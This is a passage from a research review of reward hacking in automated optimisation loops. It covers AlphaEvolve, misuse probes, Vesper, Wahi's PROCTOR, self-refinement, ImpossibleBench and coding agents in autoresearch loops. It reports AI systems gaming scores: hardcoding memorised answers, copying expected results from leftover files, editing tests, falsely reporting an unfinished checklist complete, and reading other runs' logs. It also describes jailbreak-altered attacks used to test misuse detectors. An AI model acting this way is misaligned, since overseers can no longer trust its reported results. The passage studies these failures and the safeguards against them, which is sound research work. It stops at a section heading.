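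AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, a language model that reviews the experiment before the search begins, using a prompt that lists known patterns that lead to reward hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it identified common problems effectively, but that exploits still often emerged during the search. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their support tools are effective.

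The agent's timing probably explains part of this gap. The agent reviews the setup once, before a search that may test the evaluator with tens of thousands of programs. The mathematicians often ran a short exploratory search first, revised the experiment and started again. Restarting from a clean program also removes any descendants that have inherited an exploit, which repairing the evaluator alone would not do.

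### A search for better misuse detectors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how far AlphaEvolve's gains carried over to separate test data. They were developing probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. The score combined several kinds of error on development data.

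| Test measure | Starting design | Final AlphaEvolve design |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error, main weighting | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Weighted error, missed attacks count one-fifth as much | 0.94% | 0.96% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed when altered by known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |

The improvement therefore depends on how much missed attacks matter. Apart from the second row, these figures use the main weighting, which differs from the one AlphaEvolve optimised. The search score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past safeguards, and the final design missed more of them. But it missed fewer attacks rewritten as stories, which the score also left out, so the results do not show a general decline on attacks outside the score.

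The largest gain, on very long prompts, is somewhat uncertain because it was not measured on fully held-out data. The search had received feedback from some of the long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise reserved for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated the results much, because the design also performed well on another model and other datasets. But the original attention probe did about equally well in those tests, so they provide little evidence about the gain on long prompts.

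Development error fell more than test error. Kramár and colleagues report development error only as a curve, and they believe a large early drop in it came from noise. A probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and the search favoured designs that had been lucky with those numbers. With normally distributed noise, the best of 2,500 equally good designs would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. Averaging four training runs per design would halve this overestimate. The researchers used several runs to reduce the noise.

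When a program scores well because of a lucky training run, its children inherit its design, but their training starts from new random numbers, so the luck does not carry over. The lucky parent can still hold the search back by keeping its high score and being chosen over better programs. An exploit in the code can compound over generations, because each child inherits the cause of the inflated score and can add to it.

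The same team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for generating the disguised attacks they needed for testing. In early runs, the search sometimes produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model. The scorer counted a missing response as a success, so a candidate could raise its score by preventing the response it was meant to be judged on. The team largely solved this problem by counting a missing response as a failure.

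### Can one inflated score take over?

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless. Their system, Vesper, divides its programs into five groups, called islands, with at most five programs each. It chooses a parent from the top 20% of an island with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. The top 20% of a full island is one program, so one inflated score is enough to make a program the parent 70% of the time.

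Suppose one program in a full island has an exploit, all its children inherit it, and each new program displaces the one with the lowest score. The chance that the next parent has the exploit is 0.7 at first. It rises to 0.775, 0.85 and 0.925 as the exploit spreads to two, three and four of the five programs. On average, the exploit fills the island after

1/0.7 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5 new programs.

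Vesper also copies top programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 completed programs, so the exploit could spread further. In practice, an exploit may take over more slowly, because an edit can remove it by accident.

Vesper has a second coding agent read each candidate's code after scoring and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper then excludes any candidate flagged as an exploit from the pool of parents. AlphaEvolve's critique agent, by contrast, checks the setup before any candidates exist.

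Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human solution scores 2.634. Each configuration had two runs, with a budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). Some configurations let the agents consult a history of earlier attempts.

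| Model | Attempt history | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without detection | Candidates flagged when detection was on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |

Without detection, the larger model produced programs with inflated scores above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 afterwards to find the best valid result. They write that detection improved the larger model's results, but their table shows a tie in one configuration and a lower score in the other. The experiment therefore confirms that exploits occur, but it doesn't show that they ruin the search.

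Valid results may have survived because good solutions appeared before an exploit could dominate the search. The larger model matched the best human solution after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget. A better test would compare the valid programs that each search produced after its first exploit. Detecting exploits also uses part of the budget, and Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lower scores to this. They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on one problem.

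The cut-off at 3 worked because the false scores were so extreme. It would have missed an exploit that produced a score of 2.64, which would have looked like a new record.

### When the evaluator can check the answer

In the circle problem, the user wants to maximise the sum of the radii, and a program can check whether any circles overlap. If the evaluator does this correctly, the score matches the true goal. Later programs then inherit real improvements, which accumulate in the same way that errors can.

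Wang, Su and colleagues used this approach with an open model of 8 billion parameters and reached 2.63598308, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276. Their evaluator had a small flaw that allowed circles to overlap by up to one millionth, but they could correct for it by shrinking all 26 radii by one millionth. This lowers the score by only 0.000026, much less than the lead of 0.00012, so the result still beats AlphaEvolve's.

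Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. For a prime number p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional set with at most

(2p³ + 7p² − 1) / 8

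points out of p³. With p = 5, that is 53 points out of 125. The two largest terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement lies in the smaller ones.

The evaluator tested each construction on many primes, but such tests cannot prove that it works for infinitely many. Georgiev and colleagues therefore asked Deep Think, another AI system, for proofs. In one case they used a third system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into a form that the proof-checking software Lean could verify. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand. These results are trustworthy because they passed checks outside the loop, which the search did not optimise for.

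Even in mathematics, an evaluator can measure the wrong quantity. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality contained several typos and so defined a different optimisation problem. They corrected the typos in their own version, so their results for that problem are not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

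## Rewriting prompts and answers to please an automated judge

When a program cannot check what matters, such as whether a lawyer would accept a contract review, engineers often use an LLM judge's scores to decide which instructions or answers to keep. In one version, a model rewrites a prompt over many rounds, much as AlphaEvolve rewrites programs. In another, a model revises a single answer while reading the judge's comments.

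### Prompt rewriting in production

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running prompt-rewriting loops in production. In the main loop, an agent reviews contracts by following a written prompt, and a test harness records which cases it passes. A language model called the optimiser proposes changes to the prompt, and the system keeps the version that scores best. Another loop uses the same method to rewrite the prompt of a judge that rates software repositories from 1 to 5, with the aim of bringing its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings.

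The tests consist of ten suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Seven cover compliance rules for contracts. For each clause in these suites, a human reviewer recorded whether it broke the rules, which passage was at fault, and why. Fixed rules compare the agent's verdict and chosen passage with the reviewer's, and an LLM judge decides whether the two explanations mean the same thing. In two other contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether the agent's free-form output satisfies a written requirement. The last suite contains the software repositories.

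### Four ways the score went wrong

In an early version of the loop that tuned the judge, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a short placeholder. The judge then wrote ordinary prose without the rating fields that the harness expected, and the harness filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The mean absolute error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selector adopted the broken prompt. The placeholder resembles the shorthand that language models use in place of unchanged text, so the optimiser may have removed the rubric by accident.

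If every rating was a 3, 0.92 is the average distance between the reference ratings and 3. The original judge, with an error of 0.96, therefore did worse than a program that always answers 3. Comparing the judge with such a program would have revealed the problem before the search began.

Agents in early test runs also copied answers. They had file tools and worked in folders that still contained results from previous evaluations. When an agent found a case ambiguous, it listed the folder, opened a results file and copied the expected answer. Runs with this exploit scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% (32 cases) without the file tools and old results. The exploit also produced scores of 100% on five other suites, where clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

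A mistake in the test data exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no agent reviewing honestly would do. The clean scores may slightly understate the agents' ability, because removing the file tools also caused some failures. In one baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file that it could no longer open.

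The loop also made an agent worse by following a wrong label. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever a particular string was missing from the metadata, even if the reviewer had written the opposite. It therefore gave the label "compliant" to an agreement without compulsory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as an error. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, and the agent's answers matched the label more closely.

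The remaining failure is the vocabulary change already described, in which the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in the agent's precision. The optimiser had told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The size of the increase is hard to interpret. The starting figure may have been too low, because the judge had failed at least one correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. The two figures also probably cover different sets of explanations, since none of the ten suites has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, and this could account for part of the difference.

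The four failures differ in what the system had to know:

| Failure | What raised the score | Information the exploit required |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted rubric | Default ratings of 3 | The measured error |
| Copied answers | Old results files | Access to the correct answers |
| Removed tax rules | Agreement with a wrong label | The score and verdicts on failed cases |
| Adopted vocabulary | The judge's preference for certain terms | The score and verdicts on explanations |

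Removing file access stops the copying but none of the other failures, which require only the score and feedback that a prompt-rewriting loop normally provides. Hiding the verdicts too would make the edits that cause these failures harder to find, but the selector would still keep any that the optimiser made by chance. It needs little information to do so. In the case of the deleted rubric, it only had to compare two error figures.

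Only the vocabulary case depended on a weakness in the judge's assessment. The other cases came from a default value, leftover files and a data-conversion bug, so even a perfect LLM judge would not have prevented them.

These incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often. Wahi is the sole author of the field report, and other researchers cannot reproduce its figures because the systems are internal. All the models belong to one family. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although repeating a run usually changed the result by no more than one case.

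### Attempts to repair the judge

The judge erred consistently in one direction, which makes its errors easier for a search to exploit than random ones. In one repository, a service kept allocating memory in a busy loop without releasing it. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 1. Another repository contained live login credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. The contract judge also misjudged what mattered when it failed an agent for not reporting a stray semicolon, even though the agent had reported an illegal 36-month term.

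Wahi tried to make the repository judge stricter over six rounds. His percentages correspond to the following numbers of exact matches with the reference ratings:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
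| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the output, so that the explanation came before the score. A language model writes its output in sequence, so a score written first cannot be based on the explanation, which may then just justify the number. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently.

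The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The final judge matched five more repositories than the judge in round five, but only three more than the original judge. Human engineers rated 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 ratings came from a model that Wahi had tuned to imitate the engineers, so most of the table measures agreement with another model.

The same problem affects Wahi's evidence of overfitting. A judge prompt tuned on the 15 human-rated repositories reached 80% exact agreement there but only 51.9% on the full suite. That implies it matched the ratings for 12 of those 15 repositories but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the switch from human ratings to model-made ones could explain part of it.

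### How PROCTOR separates the roles

Wahi's main remedy is PROCTOR, a system in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. It divides the work between an orchestrator, which has all the tools, and three language models that have none. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs the tests and sends the failed training cases, with their verdicts, to a model called the Critic.
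2. The Critic diagnoses the cause but may not suggest new wording.
3. The optimiser drafts a small change to the prompt, called a patch.
4. The orchestrator applies fixed checks to the patch.
5. Another model, the Teacher, judges whether the patch is general, well structured, concise and possible for the agent to follow.
6. If the patch passes both stages, the orchestrator applies it and runs the training cases again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen and repeated repairs do not help.

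The fixed checks allow one new example and two edits per patch, or five edits if the Critic calls for a larger restructuring. They reject any instruction to read files, search or run commands. They also require the prompt to keep its output format, because an earlier change of format crashed the scoring program even though the answers were correct.

Let S be the current prompt, p a patch and R the pass rate on the training cases. Let M(p) be 1 if the patch passes the fixed checks and 0 if it fails, and let T(p) be the Teacher's verdict in the same form. PROCTOR keeps the patch only if

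M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

The Teacher can therefore reject a patch that passed the fixed checks, but it cannot accept one that failed them. This order also takes little compute, and the fixed checks need almost none. In one run, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

PROCTOR also sets aside held-out cases before the first patch and never changes the split. The models that write and review patches do not see these cases, and the orchestrator extracts only the overall pass rate from them. PROCTOR issues a warning if the training score rises while the held-out score does not. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

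Finally, Wahi now deliberately plants impossible test cases, like the one that had exposed the copying, in the test suites. He calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an audit, however the agent obtained the answers. An agent could still escape detection by copying the other answers and failing the canary on purpose.

### What the safeguards can and cannot catch

PROCTOR has good defences against two of the four failures. The format check should stop a patch that deletes the rubric. Isolated workspaces prevent agents from reading old results, with canaries as a backup.

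The other two failures are harder to catch. Removing the tax rules would take only one or two edits, leave the output format intact and raise the training pass rate. Held-out cases would not reveal the mistake if their labels came from the same faulty conversion. They would not reveal the vocabulary trick either, because the same judge grades both sets and would reward the same words. A held-out set tests whether a gain extends to new cases, not whether the judge is right. The only remaining check is the Teacher, which is also an LLM judge.

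The strongest evidence that PROCTOR's gains extend to new cases comes from the suite with 100 cases. The training score rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine more passes out of 81) and the held-out score by 10.5 (two more out of 19). Wahi considers the similar rises unlikely to be a coincidence. But repeating a run can change the result by one case, and an LLM judge graded both sets, so the scores could have risen because the agent improved or because it became better at pleasing the judge.

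Over roughly fifty rounds, PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Three of these do not support Wahi's claim that each was a harmful change the system prevented. The optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per patch while the fixed check allowed only one, so the two patches with too many examples may have been harmless. The placeholder had already won in the early prototype, where Wahi says only a human audit caught it.

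The six falls in the pass rate are better evidence for testing a patch after applying it. The Teacher had approved the patch in each case, and one patch reduced a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The field report does not compare PROCTOR with a simpler loop, so it cannot show how many failures the separation of roles prevented. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper.

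### Retries that converge on the grader

If the Teacher rejects a patch, the optimiser receives its objections and may try again, up to three times. The optimiser starts afresh each round but keeps the earlier drafts and objections during these retries, so each rejection gives it more information about what this Teacher will accept. Wahi acknowledges that a patch accepted on the third attempt "may simply be better targeted at the Teacher."

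Retries weaken the review even if the optimiser learns nothing from them. Suppose the Teacher wrongly approves 20% of bad patches, and the optimiser submits three independent bad drafts. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Feedback can raise that probability by helping the optimiser tailor the next draft. Clearing its memory between attempts would remove the tailoring but not the extra chances. Testing patches afterwards catches those that lower the pass rate, but a patch that gets past both the Teacher and the scoring judge will survive.

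The Teacher also has to decide whether a new rule is general or fits only the training cases. Suppose a patch adds a maximum contract length. The rule is sound if the number comes from a professional standard, but it may not apply elsewhere if the optimiser derived the number from three failed cases. The wording could be identical either way, so the Teacher has to guess where the rule came from.

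Fixed checks also have weaknesses. The check for tool instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list, and fixed scoring rules can be consistently wrong. For example, the compliance suites accept a quoted passage only if the words it shares with the reviewer's passage make up at least half of all the words in the two combined. If the reviewer marked 50 words and the agent quoted only the 20 of them that mattered, the overlap would be 40% and a correct answer would fail. Persuasive wording does not affect this rule, but an optimiser can still learn to satisfy it by quoting more text.

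Wahi reports no fixed remedy for judges that rank minor faults above serious ones or reject correct explanations with unfamiliar wording. He has proposed but not tested a design that splits the judge into four roles: one collects facts, two argue opposite sides, and one decides. Certain confirmed defects would also automatically cap the score.

### Revising an answer within one conversation

A score can also change a model's behaviour within a single conversation, if the model reads it before trying again. Researchers call the resulting failures in-context reward hacking. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues apply the term to cases where a model pursues an objective during use and causes harmful side effects. Others use it more broadly for scores that rise without a matching improvement in the answer.

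In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a model that revised 23 human-written college application essays using feedback from another copy of itself. In each of five rounds, the judge copy wrote comments and gave scores from 1 to 10, and the writer copy revised the essay. Three human graders scored each version using the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one version from the same sequence of revisions.

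With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose again in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence of a mechanism than of how current models behave.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could each see. For GPT-3.5, sharing the same context affected the gap more than the length of that context did. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

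The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that generators and evaluators often settle on shared blind spots. However, a fresh copy of the judge, which saw only the current essay, gave scores close to the human ones. If the inflated scores had come from a general blind spot in the model, this copy should have overrated the essays too. It seems more likely that the history changed how the judge scored them. In that case, a fresh judge would remove much of the inflation but would not improve the essays.

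### Finding an exploit by reflecting on the reward

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether feedback helps models find exploits they otherwise rarely produce. After each failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to improve. The model then tried again in the same conversation, with its weights unchanged.

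In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist for an expensive training run is complete. Some items assigned to the model are unfinished, and it is too late to complete them. The model receives a reward of 1 if it reports that the checklist is complete and −1 if it does not. GPT-4o-mini never received the reward of 1 in 10,240 single attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 conversations. GPT-4o succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, success rates reached up to 97%, depending on the model.

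More attempts alone do not explain GPT-4o-mini's result. It had no successes in 10,240 single attempts, so its true success rate per attempt was very likely below about 0.03%. Even at that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed in only about 0.3% of conversations. Reading the reward and reflecting on it therefore made the exploit much easier to find. Hiding the reward would probably have helped here, unlike in the prompt-rewriting loop, where the selector could keep an exploit that the optimiser had found by accident.

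These rates do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because honest reports could never earn the reward and the instructions kept asking the model to improve. The two o1 models were also tested in only 32 conversations each. In a more extreme task, where success required changing the code that computed the reward, reflection alone never led to an exploit. After fine-tuning on successful exploits found through reflection, GPT-4o-mini changed its reward code on rare occasions in two of three training runs.

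### Correct programs and wrong feedback

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the feedback itself is wrong, as in Wahi's case of the missing tax clauses. In *COBALT*, which mainly presents a method for training models to write code, they gave models 184 programming problems with four public tests each, and made two of the four wrong by swapping their expected outputs. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed. Separate hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

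A correct program fails only the two altered tests, so all the feedback it receives is wrong. The models changed many correct programs in response. The table gives the share of programs that passed the hidden tests, for models whose weights did not change during the experiment:

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
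| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved as it revised its programs against unaltered tests, so revision alone does not explain its decline. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a wrong test and then undid the change when it was given a correct one, so its results swung from round to round.

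In one task, which was to recognise prime numbers, an altered test wrongly expected 0 to count as prime. The model added a special case that returned "True" for 0 and wrote in a comment that the feedback required it. Such obvious special cases were relatively rare. For most models, the most common change was to reinterpret the problem, which accounted for 40% to 70% of the cases that Chen and colleagues identified. Reinterpretations are harder to spot because the revised program can look like a sensible solution to a slightly different problem. GPT-5 classified the cases and agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 examples they checked by hand.

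It is debatable whether following a wrong test should count as reward hacking. A programmer who trusts the tests might make the same change, and half the public tests in this experiment were wrong. But the problem descriptions remained correct, so the models had some basis for rejecting the feedback. The experiment also shows that this kind of failure can occur without an LLM judge, because ordinary software tests provided all the feedback.

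Training could make the problem worse or better. Qwen3 8B made 229 such changes before reinforcement learning with ordinary feedback and 855 afterwards. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong feedback to the training data but still rewarded programs that passed the correct hidden tests, the number fell to 85. That model scored slightly lower on a separate programming benchmark with correct feedback, reaching 37.4% after eight revisions instead of 38.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become more reluctant to act on feedback, even when the feedback was right.

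## Coding agents before and after the answers were hidden

In an autoresearch loop, a coding agent working unattended repeatedly edits a program, runs a fixed evaluation script, and keeps the change if the score improves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the pattern in March 2026 with an experiment in which agents improved a language model's training script over hundreds of attempts. The agent reads the evaluation script's feedback before each edit, so restricting what it can read could matter more here than in best-of-n, where the generator never receives a score.

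Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran such a loop before and after removing the correct answers from the feedback. They also changed three other things at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of hiding the answers.

### The task and the loop

The task came from an application that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. A program receives an automatic transcript of a recording and must identify which verses the person recited and which words belong to each. If the recording is not a recitation, the program should decline to answer. The data consisted of 258 recordings from the application's users, including four that were not recitations.

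The score is a sum of errors, so lower is better:

score = detection error + split error + abstention error.

Detection error measures whether the program found the right verses. Split error is the share of words it assigned to the wrong verse, and abstention error is the share of non-recitations it failed to reject. Every run began with a program that gave no answer for any recording, which scores 2.

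The researchers compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents had instructions to try one idea at a time, undo any change that did not improve the score, and prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. They could not edit the scoring script.

In the first study, the script's failure report printed the correct verse numbers for every recording the program got wrong. The study had no held-out set, so the final score came from the same 258 recordings the agent had been working on.

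### Memorised verses

| Run | Final error | Experiments | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

The mean error was 0.0783 for Claude Code and 0.0071 for Codex. All six programs standardised the spelling, looked for short word sequences that identified the chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex's errors were between 0.026 and 0.044, so its lead was much smaller than at the end.

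Codex gained much of the rest by memorising answers. One of its programs mapped a single garbled transcript directly to the correct verse. Another merged two segments only if certain words were missing, a condition that fitted one recording. Claude Code refused to write special cases for individual recordings and described the remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable."

Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers measured memorisation by counting the distinct six-digit strings in each final program. The count requires no judgement but may include a few legitimate constants, such as chapter boundaries.

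Submitting the answer key itself would have given an error of about 0.008, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. Two of the Codex programs got a lower error by treating these recordings differently from the key.

Claude Code also exerted less optimisation pressure. The instructions defined a plateau as about 15 experiments without improvement, but its runs ended after only 12 or 13 experiments, and it discarded at most four of them. The study therefore cannot show whether Claude Code would have started memorising in longer runs.

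### The second study

Askarbekuly and colleagues then redesigned the experiment in four ways:

- They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out set and left 151 for the loop to train on.
- They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure report.
- They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised training answers would not carry over to it.
- They gave each run a fresh copy of the project, without the project's history, other runs' code or the held-out data.

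None of the resulting programs contained a hardcoded verse number. The table shows held-out error with and without the abstention component:

| Run | Experiments | Training error | Held-out error, detection and split | Held-out error, full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
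| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.0882 | 0.5882 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

In two runs, Codex still reduced the training error almost to zero. The held-out error of those programs was about ten times as high, so the training score remained misleading even without memorised verse numbers. The other Codex run stopped after eight experiments with a much higher training error, but it did about as well at detecting and splitting verses in new recordings. This suggests that the extra experiments in the longer runs achieved little, and Askarbekuly and colleagues describe them as wasted effort rather than harmful. They published every intermediate program, so others could check this by scoring each one on the held-out recordings.

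Codex's mean held-out error for detection and splitting was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, although the researchers had expected Codex's solutions to transfer badly. With three runs per agent, this is weak evidence of a real difference. Claude Code's best run beat two of the Codex runs, and if the agents were equally good, a result favouring Codex at least this strongly would occur by chance 20% of the time.

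On the full score, Claude Code did better on average (0.121 against 0.251 for Codex), because one Codex program mistook a non-recitation for a recitation. The held-out set contained only two non-recitations, so that mistake added 0.5 to the program's error. The same mistake accounts for most of the evidence for one of the researchers' predictions, that the gap between training and held-out error would be much larger for Codex. They report that Codex's gap was 4.5 times as large as Claude Code's, but the ratio is about 1.2 without the abstention component.

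The loop was still useful, as its best Codex program replaced a hand-built system that had an error of 0.760 on the held-out recordings. Excluding a missed non-recitation, the errors are about 0.26 for the hand-built system and 0.079 for the Codex program. The researchers used the held-out scores to choose which program to deploy, so 0.079 is probably slightly too low.

### Why the memorising stopped

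Every Codex run hardcoded between 19 and 41 numbers before the answers were hidden, and no run hardcoded any afterwards. That difference is too consistent to dismiss as noise, even with three runs per study, but its cause is less clear. The likelier causes are the missing answers, the warning about the held-out set and the isolation of the runs. Holding back recordings is a less likely cause because the agent never sees them, so their removal could affect it only by leaving it less training data.

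Askarbekuly and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they argue that removing the verse numbers from the report left the agents nothing to memorise against. Each isolated copy still contained the training recordings, and the scoring script needed their labels, so the answers may have been on disk. An agent could also have identified many verses by comparing a transcript with the text of the Quran, and repeated scoring can reveal hidden labels. A memorised answer would have lowered the training error, so the loop would have kept it under its rule.

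The warning may therefore explain much of the change. In their conclusion, the researchers write that memorisation disappeared "with one paragraph of disclosure," but elsewhere they caution that their experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Two other coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, also produced no hardcoded answers in three runs each under the new rules. Neither tool had been tested in the first study, so these runs do not show that the new rules prevented hardcoding.

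The researchers isolated the runs because the agents had used information sources that nobody had listed as data. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used the project's shared version history to read logs from the first study and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs on this repo" in its long-term memory. The instructions did not forbid any of this. The researchers discarded and repeated the contaminated runs.

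The runs in the first study also shared a version history, so a later run could have read an earlier run's work. Askarbekuly and colleagues reply that copying a Claude Code program would not have produced 39 hardcoded numbers. But one Codex run could have copied from another, in which case the three Codex results would not be independent.

### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied models' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a test might require a function to return two different values for the same input. A program that follows the description must fail, so any pass counts as cheating. They instructed the models to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it.

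With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of 349 software repair tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Restricting access had these effects:

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Stopped edits to the tests but not other exploits | Close to that with full access |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower than with full access |

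Read-only access was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. Read-only access does not stop a model from writing a special case for a test it can read, or from returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The scoring script in the first recitation study was also read-only, and Codex still memorised the answers.

Hiding the tests worked so well partly because of how Zhong and colleagues built the tasks. An altered test passes only if the code returns a particular wrong result, which a model is unlikely to produce unless it has seen the test. Other exploits, such as deleting the rubric in Wahi's prompt-rewriting loop, don't require knowing a specific expected value. The near-zero rate therefore shows only how well hiding works against exploits that do.

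Honest performance fell because hiding the tests removed legitimate information along with the opportunity to cheat. When the description leaves the required behaviour open, a programmer can learn it from the tests.

Stricter instructions sometimes reduced cheating almost as much as hiding the tests did. On a set of shorter programming problems, they cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, although it could still read the tests. With the same instructions, o3's rate was still 33%. On the repair tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Results from other tasks therefore cannot show whether the warning in the second recitation study had a large or small effect.

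Letting the models end a repair task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The experiments cover only Python code and one kind of cheating, and a language model wrote the altered tests, according to a longer version of *ImpossibleBench*.

Answers that a model can find elsewhere also inflate ordinary test scores. The coding-tool company Cursor compared a standard evaluation setup with a stricter one, and the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. Cursor attributes such gaps to reward hacking, including the use of known fixes. These are a vendor's own figures, and a stricter setup may also remove legitimate help.

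### Visible tests and held-out tests

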